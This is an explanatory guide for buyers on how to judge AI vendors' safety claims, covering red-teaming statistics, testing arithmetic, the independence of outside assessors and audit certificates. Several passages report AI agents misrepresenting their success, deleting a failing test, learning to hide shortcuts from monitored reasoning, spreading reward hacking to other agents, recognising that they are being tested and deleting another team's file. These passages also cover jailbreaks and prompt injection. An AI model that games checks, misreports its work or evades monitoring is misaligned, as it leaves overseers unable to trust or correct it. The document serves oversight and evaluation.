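Red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system, can find failures that nobody thought to include in a benchmark. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a red team that finds nothing shows only that those attackers didn't find one with the skills and time they had.

Red-teaming exercises vary enormously in scale. A vendor could say that it had red-teamed its product after three employees tested it for a week. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes the results of a much larger exercise, a November 2026 competition in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models in 12 days. They broke through the safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to break to 11.4% for the easiest.

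Safeguard tests measure whether protections such as refusals and filters work. A filter can fail because it doesn't detect some kinds of harmful request, or because a determined user can get around it. Google reports on these separately, as "coverage evaluations" and "adversarial robustness". A buyer should also ask how often the safeguards block legitimate requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a jailbreak test but would be useless to a poisons nurse asking about overdoses.

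Someone also has to decide which replies count as failures. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models gave dishonest answers that fooled every monitor that looked only at the output. They also cite research showing that differences in reported attack success often come from how testers measured it rather than how good the attacks were. A vendor's 99% and a competitor's 97% may therefore not be comparable.

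### Human uplift trials

A human uplift trial measures how much a model helps people do a task. Researchers give the task to two groups, let only one use the model, and compare the results. This is more direct evidence about misuse than a benchmark score, because the danger usually comes from a person working with the model rather than from the model alone.

These trials have serious limits, though. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so they use a harmless substitute or a written plan. Volunteers may also be less skilled or less determined than a real attacker. And small trials can easily miss an effect. For example, if 7 of 20 people succeed with the model and 4 of 20 succeed without it, the difference could well be due to chance. A vendor that reports "no significant uplift" should say how many people took part and how large an effect the trial could have detected.

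Buyers can use the same design for ordinary harms. A hospital could randomly assign doctors to write notes with or without an AI scribe and then count the errors in each set. It would learn more about its own risk this way than from most of the published evidence on the underlying model.

### Monitoring and incident records

Records of real use avoid the artificial conditions of a test. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents for the research group Transluce. In about 2% of sessions, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in a similar share it seriously evaded monitoring. One agent said it had converted a set of software tests when it had deleted one it failed to convert.

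These percentages are useful because Zhang counted all the sessions, including those in which nothing went wrong. Most incident collections have no such total. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 incidents reported by users and rates 121 of them as severe, but describes the incidents as "reports, not verified events". A buyer can use a collection like this to choose which failures to test for, but not to estimate how often they happen, because nobody knows how many uses went well or how many failures went unreported.

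A vendor may have a longer incident list than its competitors only because it looks harder for incidents. A vendor's claim that it has had no incidents is useful evidence only if it also explains how it looks for them, how long it has been looking, and how many uses it examined.

### What a reader needs to check a claim

Vishwarupe and colleagues list what a reader would need to evaluate five common types of claim, and what is usually missing. The table restates their list in plainer terms.

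| Example claim | What a reader needs | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on a benchmark | The prompts, how the judge worked, the scoring rules and the model version | The prompts, the instructions to graders and the reason for the threshold |
| Training reduced toxic outputs by 80% | The training settings, the model that scored outputs during training, the test set-up and the original model | The scoring model and the test set-up |
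| An outside red team found no weapons uplift above the threshold | The test protocol, the threshold and the reason for it, and the scope of the test | The protocol and the reason for the threshold |
| The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | The jailbreaks, the written principles used in training, the scoring rules and the exact model | The jailbreaks and the scoring rules |
| The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope, the method, the graders' qualifications and the scoring criteria | A clear method and independent access |

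Researchers arguing for stricter rules say that developers disclose least about the claims that matter most. A researcher can rerun an ordinary image-recognition test from published code and data, while a conclusion that a model poses no unacceptable risk may come with no traceable method. Their list of gaps is a judgement, not a count, but it is consistent with the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which they cite and which gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100.

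Developers have a fair reason for some of this secrecy. Publishing working jailbreaks would help attackers, and a published benchmark can end up in the next model's training data. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore propose three levels of disclosure. Developers would normally publish the material. If publication would be dangerous, they would show it confidentially to qualified reviewers. If they could do neither, they could still make the claim, but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

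That last rule is useful in a sales conversation. A buyer usually can't inspect a vendor's tests of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, and wouldn't know how to judge them. The buyer can still ask whether anyone outside the company has seen the material, and give the claim less weight if nobody has.

### The arithmetic of 99%

A refusal rate of 99% sounds close to complete protection, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chance of the next, then the chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

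1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or about 63%

The chance of at least one success is about 10% with 10 attempts and about 95% with 300. Whether a refusal rate is acceptable also depends on how much damage one success would do.

The buyer also needs to know how many attempts the 99% is based on. One failure in 100 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of more than 5%. Ten failures in 1,000 attempts also give 99%, but make a true failure rate above 2% unlikely.

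A perfect score leaves uncertainty too. Suppose a vendor tests its scribe on 300 independent consultations and finds no wrong drugs. If the true failure rate were 1%, the scribe would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all 300 without a mistake:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

In statistical terms, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 1%, meaning that a higher rate would have produced a clean test less than 5% of the time. Across 100,000 requests, a 1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't rule out 1,000.

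If a test produces no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. To bring that bound down to one failure in 10,000, a vendor would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Few vendors will have run that many by hand, so a claim that a failure "never happens" almost always goes beyond the testing.

### When attempts are not independent

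Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, but often they aren't. An attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first, so the true risk may be higher than 63%. Once somebody finds a working jailbreak, other people can copy it, and the refusal rate for that prompt may fall to almost nothing. But if the attacker sends the same failed prompt 100 times, the risk may be much lower than 63%.

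The results of Gray Swan's competition suggest that an attack's success depends heavily on the attacker. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average. If every message had had the same independent 2.8% chance of success, almost anyone who sent that many would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants did. Some probably gave up after a few messages. Even so, the successes seem to have come disproportionately from skilled participants, so an average success rate is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could achieve.

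Similar test cases cause the opposite problem by making a clean result look stronger than it is. If a vendor's 300 test consultations are 10 consultations with small changes in wording, they may provide little more information than 10 trials. With no failures in 10 trials, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 26%, compared with about 1% for 300 independent trials.

AI agents that work together can copy each other's failures. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat. If a vendor sells a team of agents but has tested them only one at a time, the failure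 rate it reports could be far too low.

### An indicator that improved

A safety measure can also improve while the behaviour it is supposed to track gets worse. Google found a case of this in a small training run that was not part of any model it sells. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that Google had a penalty for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied it to the model's written reasoning.

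Over the course of training, the model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, judging by how often its reasoning contained words related to cheating. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, according to the passage of Google's report quoted in Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who watched only the first measure would have wrongly concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

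In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably taught the model to stop mentioning them. It was one small run, and signs of a shortcut in a solution don't prove that the model took one, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

If a hospital punishes staff for reporting mistakes, its error reports will fall whether or not its patients are safer. The same can happen in any organisation, so when a vendor shows a chart of falling incidents, the buyer should ask whether the vendor also checked the outcomes directly, and whether it trained the model, or rewarded its staff, on the same number it now offers as evidence.

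### Comparing vendors on the same test

When each vendor designs its own test, a buyer can't easily tell whether a better score reflects a safer product or an easier test. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, helps by running many models through the same benchmarks. It covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models, though not every model is tested on every benchmark. The company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

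Its reward-hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one scenario, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 models in between 8.0% and 19.5%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

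Buyers could not have learned this from the vendors' own descriptions. A gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, but smaller gaps are less certain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and the best Gemini 4 score, which has its own margin of error, is just above that range. The benchmark has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan's five repeats of each variant don't add new ones. A lead of a few points is therefore not a good reason to choose one model over another.

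The ranking also depends on the risk. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. A company whose agent reads emails from strangers might care more about this attack than about cheating.

Before relying on a score from the tracker, a buyer should check whether it belongs to the exact model and set-up in the product, and what the percentage measures. The reward-hacking score is a share of runs, while the scores for chemical and biological misuse give the chance that an attacker succeeds in one attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.9% for biological misuse would become about 25% over ten independent attempts, and Gemini 4 Neon's 6.2% would become about 47%. Because the test items are private, outsiders can't judge whether the scenarios are realistic or the grading is fair. Gray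 Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so the buyer should read its independence policy.

### Evidence questions to ask

A large developer should be able to answer most of these questions from its system card. A small vendor may have to run a new test to answer some of them, and its willingness to do so is informative.

- What exactly did you test, and on what date? The answer should name the model version and say which safeguards, tools and instructions were active.
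- Which harm did the test measure? A score for weapons or hacking says almost nothing about errors in medical notes.
- How many cases did you run, how different were they from each other, and how many failed? A percentage without these numbers is hard to interpret.
- What counted as a failure, and who or what decided? If an AI model graded the answers, ask how often people checked its grades and disagreed.
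- What result would have made you delay or change the product, and did you choose that number before the test?
- How does the failure rate change after 10 or 100 attempts by someone who is trying to break the system?
- How often do the safeguards block legitimate requests like ours?
- How did you check that the model hadn't cheated, seen the answers in training or recognised that it was in a test?
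- What has gone wrong in real use, out of how many uses, and how did you look for it?
- Can we see some of the failures? Even a few real examples show what the vendor counts as a failure and how serious the failures are.
- If the details are confidential, who outside the company has seen them?
- What did you not test? A vendor that can't name anything probably hasn't thought hard about the limits of its evidence.

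## Who verified the claim, with what access and independence

Much of the evidence behind a safety claim is confidential, and a buyer may lack the skill to judge the rest. Vendors therefore like to say that an independent party has verified the claim. That can describe an evaluator who spent eleven weeks working inside a developer with its internal data, or one who read a single document and whose report the developer could have blocked. METR published one assessment of each kind about Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, sixteen days apart.

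### What "independently verified" leaves out

To know how much a verification is worth, a buyer needs five facts about it:

- who chose the assessor, and who paid
- what the assessor could see, from the public product to internal models, records and staff
- what the assessor set out to check
- whether the assessor could publish its findings
- whether the developer could remove parts of the report or block it altogether

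A buyer who gets a good answer to one of these questions, such as who paid, learns little about the others. SecureBio, a group that tests AI models for biological risks, asks some companies to cover the cost of its work. It discloses in every public report whether it took funding, refuses money that depends on the results, and keeps control of its methods and analysis. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and model evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although it accepts free use of the developers' models. Yet when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the evaluation before METR could publish it.

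An unpaid assessor still depends on the developer for access. If it hopes to assess the next model too, it has some reason to avoid offending the developer.

### Confirming a developer's work or testing by other methods

An assessor can check the developer's work or use its own methods to test the model. The Frontier Model Forum calls these "confirmation" and "robustness" assessments, respectively.

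The most direct way to confirm a result is to rerun the developer's test. This can expose scoring errors or a result that changes when someone rewords a prompt slightly. But the assessor needs a nearly identical model and full details of the original procedure, which are often hard to get.

An assessor can also review the design of a test without running it. A biologist might notice that a test of weapons-making ability measures general knowledge of microbes, but wouldn't notice that the developer's staff had run it wrongly. In a broader review, the assessor examines the whole argument from the test results to the decision to release the model, looking for weak steps such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as proof of safety. Because the assessor works from documents, the review shows how the developer meant its safeguards to work, which may not be how they work in practice.

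Testing by other methods can find problems that the developer never thought to look for. But the results are harder to compare with the developer's because no technical standards exist for such tests. If the results disagree, an outsider may not be able to tell which are right.

OpenAI has used both approaches. For GPT-5, outside groups applied their own methods to risks such as deception and hacking. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it through further training. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few outsiders had the equipment to repeat those experiments, so outside reviewers assessed OpenAI's methods and results instead. OpenAI changed the experiments in response to some of their suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting others, but the reviewers still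 had to trust OpenAI's measurements.

A review of documents can still seriously weaken a claim. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about the dangers of automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. However, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of its report.

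Developers also hire outsiders to help with internal testing, for example when they need a specialist or more staff during a busy period. The Frontier Model Forum includes this among the functions of third-party assessment, but says it is less about evaluating safety claims. A vendor that presents such work as verification is counting its own testing as an independent check.

### Factories that could not choose their auditors

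The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required its most polluting factories to have outside auditors measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Similarly, AI developers who pay for an assessment usually choose the assessor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's regulator over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. For each factory in the new system, the researchers chose an auditor at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers visited a random sample of the factories soon after the auditors and measured the same pollutants again (a back-check). In the second year, auditors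 also earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

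The lesson about incentives probably transfers to AI, because an auditor in any industry has a reason to please a client that can replace it next year. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Central payment might have achieved far less if nobody had repeated the measurements.

Back-checks are also the hardest part to copy for AI. Smoke has a legal limit, and a second engineer with the same instrument should get a similar reading. There is no agreed measure for most of the severe risks from AI, and only a few organisations have the skills to check a frontier developer. With so few assessors, assigning them at random would make little difference. Gujarat's regulator could also punish factories that broke the limit, which gave them a reason to respond to honest reports.

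A buyer can run a small back-check of its own, however. Suppose a vendor reports the results of 300 test cases. The buyer picks 30 at random and asks to watch the vendor run them again. If the vendor had misreported 10% of its results, the chance of finding at least one false result would be:

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96, or about 96%

The buyer should choose the cases itself, after the vendor has handed over its results. A model can answer the same question differently on different days, so a single mismatch is a reason to look closer rather than proof of dishonesty.

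### AI Assurance Levels

Outside assessments vary widely in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe this level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.

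At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors would rely less and less on trusting the company, and at AAL-4 they could rule out deception about anything important. Neither level was technically or organisationally feasible when the proposal appeared in January 2026. Every current assessment therefore relies on the developer being honest to some degree, and a vendor that claims otherwise is overstating its assurance.

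Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and want standard terms of engagement so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before starting the new job. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which assess AI developers and could gain from greater demand for audits. The proposed safeguards would restrict their own organisations too, which makes the proposal easier to trust.

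A vendor should not call a check an audit if the assessor doesn't. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it never intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

Researchers have begun to work on the technical obstacles to deeper audits. One is that developers don't want to hand over a model's weights, and assessors don't want to hand over test questions that the developer could use in training. AVERI, the research institute where Brundage works, tested a way around this on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the encrypted questions and weights were loaded into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer, after both sides had approved the code that would run there. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. This keeps a test secret, but doesn't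 help an auditor find out how a company makes its decisions.

### The usual terms for outside testing

Until late 2026, most outside assessors tested a model for a short time under a confidentiality agreement. In 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with assessors. Assessors needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and the contracts defined confidential information to include the assessor's own work and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, offered payment to every assessor, and never made payment depend on the results.

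OpenAI approved detailed reports by METR, Apollo Research and others, but readers can't easily tell whether an assessor softened a finding to get approval.

Time was often short as well. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive or sabotage the people they work for, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking. It could read the model's written reasoning on only two of those days. Three days may be enough to find frequent misbehaviour, but not to rule out misbehaviour that is rare or well hidden.

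More time with the model might not have solved the problem of models that recognise a test. When Apollo Research tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the model misbehaved much less than its predecessors, but it also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, in one case writing "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". These mentions made Apollo less confident in the good result. Records of how a model behaves in the developer's everyday work would help, but outsiders can see them only with access to the company's internal systems.

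Participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and shared non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and each developer then approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

### Anthropic's changing terms for METR

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. It also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". The pledge doesn't specify how much the evaluators may see or publish, so companies could meet it in very different ways.

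Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto what they published. The company could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

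Five days later, METR published a review it had agreed to do under older and much weaker terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

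That is reassuring about this review, but a veto affects how a buyer should read all the published reviews. Suppose outsiders write ten reviews of a developer, five favourable and five critical, and the developer blocks four of the critical ones. The public sees six reviews, five of them favourable, and the reviewers could truthfully state in each that the developer had redacted nothing. METR's critical review in May makes this less of a worry with Anthropic. With an unfamiliar vendor, the buyer should ask whether any assessor has finished a report that was never published.

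METR's next publication, on 5 November, drew on far more evidence to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a developer whose models improve very quickly may have less time to notice and fix dangers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's evaluators, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and conducted about fifteen interviews. They also studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they did not use the unreleased models and had not asked to.

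In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three times. The published version begins with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

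Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

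Anthropic's right to redact covered any non-public information, which is broader than the power to redact "certain sensitive findings" that it described in October. METR began this work in August, before the new terms, so it may not be a fair test of them. A buyer should wait for a report written wholly under the new terms before concluding that Anthropic's redactions will be narrow.

Access still let METR learn something that no outsider could have found alone. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, in which Anthropic added that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded that factor. One of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed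 a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement became public despite Anthropic's right to redact.

### Doubts about the assessors

Some critics have questioned METR's independence because of its connections rather than its contracts. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center. In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the centre. Its co-chief executive at the time, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei. Ties like these are common in a field this small, and they don't show that METR has favoured anyone. A buyer can weigh them against METR's record, which includes two published disagreements with Anthropic in 2026.

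Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting firm, raises a more ordinary conflict of interest. In September, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and agreed to fund the work directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. An unfavourable report could therefore embarrass Anthropic, which pays Accenture and supplies a tool that Accenture has built into its own business.

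This arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's stated criteria for evaluators, which include financial and operational independence. Anthropic acknowledged the problem and said that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither source existed yet. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Auditors in Gujarat became more honest under a system that included a central fund, which supports Anthropic's preference for pooled money. Until such a fund exists, a buyer should give more weight to assessors that don't depend on the developer's business.

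### Four pilots at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would start with more limited pilots.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the models' written reasoning would reveal it.

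METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. It will publish some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. It seems closer to extra help with OpenAI's own testing than to verification.

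Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of the other pilot in unusual detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating. OpenAI had to approve each person and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

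Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that OpenAI had promised much more. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that talking to staff matters because they "tell you what you're missing". Assessors who see only the records they request can miss problems they don't know to ask about.

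If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo Research, Apollo must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, so an employee who fears reprisals might say nothing. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a safety monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or records showing the gap.

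OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said the assessors were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots and the choice of assessors, and thought they plausibly met the White House Accord, but concluded that they fell short of Altman's promise.

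The assessors defend their terms partly on the grounds that they have the right to describe them. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. It can explain how redactions affected its conclusions, list the questions it couldn't answer, and report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will report what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

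Apollo Research has already used this right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo Research's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and might have left the group unable to answer its main questions. Under the contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025, an assessor would have needed permission to say so. The right to describe limits lets a buyer see that an inconclusive result may be due to the developer's restrictions, though it doesn't give the assessor more access.

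The table compares the terms of five assessments from 2026.

| Assessment | What the assessor could see | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The final model, a version without guardrails, written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic's risk report, October | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
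| METR on the speed of Anthropic's research, November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, training records, monitoring data and approved staff | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, and unconfirmed statements by staff stay private |
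| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | A handful of models, selected internal tests and transcripts | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

### Deep access or full publication

Suppose a buyer is choosing between two developers and wants to know which has the better verification. One let outsiders work in its offices for three months, but the outsiders' public report leaves out most of the evidence. The other gave nobody special access, but an assessor tested its public product and published every prompt, answer and score.

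If the vendor claims that its assistant ignores malicious instructions hidden in web pages, the published test is better evidence. The buyer can read the failures, judge whether the prompts resemble its own work, and have someone rerun them. It doesn't have to trust the assessor, and the developer had no chance to edit the result. METR has similarly tested models by the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement.

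The published test is little help with claims about what happens inside the developer. Prompting a public product cannot show whether the company's monitors catch its own misbehaving agents, or whether its staff found a danger and left it out of the system card. The redacted report may be the only outside evidence on such questions, in which case the buyer has to decide whether to trust the people who wrote it.

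That trust is more reasonable if the assessor could publish its conclusions in full, could say where redactions mattered, and has criticised the same developer before. METR's November assessment does well on all three counts. If the developer could have blocked the report, or if the assessor couldn't say that something was missing, a favourable conclusion should count for much less.

The buyer should also consider what kind of information is missing, because a hospital needs to know how often the model ignored its instructions but has little need to know how the developer trains models faster. Deep access is more useful for judging whether the developer's account of severe risks is honest than for judging harm to the hospital's patients.

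### Verification questions to ask

A small vendor may have had no outside check of its AI, except perhaps a security certificate. "Nobody has checked this" is an acceptable answer to the first question, and more useful than a vague yes. A vendor that relies on checks of the underlying model should get the answers from the model's developer.

- Who checked the claim, and where can we read their findings in their own words? A developer's summary may leave out the reservations.
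- Who chose the assessor, and could you reject individual members of its team?
- Did you pay the assessor or give it anything else of value, such as free use of your models? Ask too whether it buys from the developer, sells to it or owns shares in it.
- What did you ask the assessor to check? Did it want to check anything else that you refused?
- Did it review your documents, repeat your tests or use its own methods?
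- Which models, records and staff could it see, and for how long? "Full access" is not an answer unless the vendor can list what it included.
- Could employees speak to the assessor without your approval or knowledge?
- Could you have stopped publication, and has any assessor completed a report that you did not allow it to publish?
- What did you remove from the report, and did any conclusion depend on it? The assessor should have been free to answer this publicly.
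- What changed between the draft you saw and the final version?
- Where did the assessor disagree with you, and what did you do about it?
- What was the assessor unable to determine? If the report doesn't say, ask the assessor directly.

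## What certificates and audit reports attest

Few vendors will ever have METR or Apollo Research working in their offices. An ordinary vendor asked who has checked its claims usually sends the buyer a certificate or an audit report from a standard scheme. Most of these schemes examine controls, the rules and mechanisms a company uses to prevent or catch particular failures. Only one scheme in the table requires anyone to test how the AI behaves.

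| Document | What the assessment covers | Who carries it out | How often | Tests of AI behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | The design of the vendor's controls over its systems and data, on one date | An accounting firm | Often once, before a first Type 2 report | No |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Whether those controls worked over a period | An accounting firm | Usually every year | No |
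| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the organisation manages its AI work | A certification body | A full audit every three years, with a smaller one each year between | No |
| STAR for AI Level 1 | The vendor's own answers about AI security | The vendor, sometimes with software that grades the answers | When the vendor renews its answers | No |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | An ISO certificate together with AI security controls | Mainly a certification body | Follows the ISO certificate | No |
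| AIUC-1 certificate | One AI agent and the controls around it | An auditor, and the company that owns the standard | Attack tests every quarter | Yes |

### Inside a SOC 2 report

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, sets the criteria for SOC 2. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required, so a vendor that handles patient records can have a valid SOC 2 report that doesn't cover privacy.

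The Journal of Accountancy, AICPA's magazine, lists the main parts of the report. The vendor describes its system, and its management asserts that the description is fair and the controls are suitable. An accounting firm then gives its opinion on the same points. Only the firm's opinion makes the document a third-party assessment, since management's assertion is the vendor's own claim.

Some documents presented as SOC 2 reports contain no auditor's opinion. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, by the audit firm Linford & Co, describes a client whose software supplier had produced its own "SOC 2" without an auditor. The document contained a system description, a list of controls and management's assertion. Linford & Co recommends looking for the signed opinion first.

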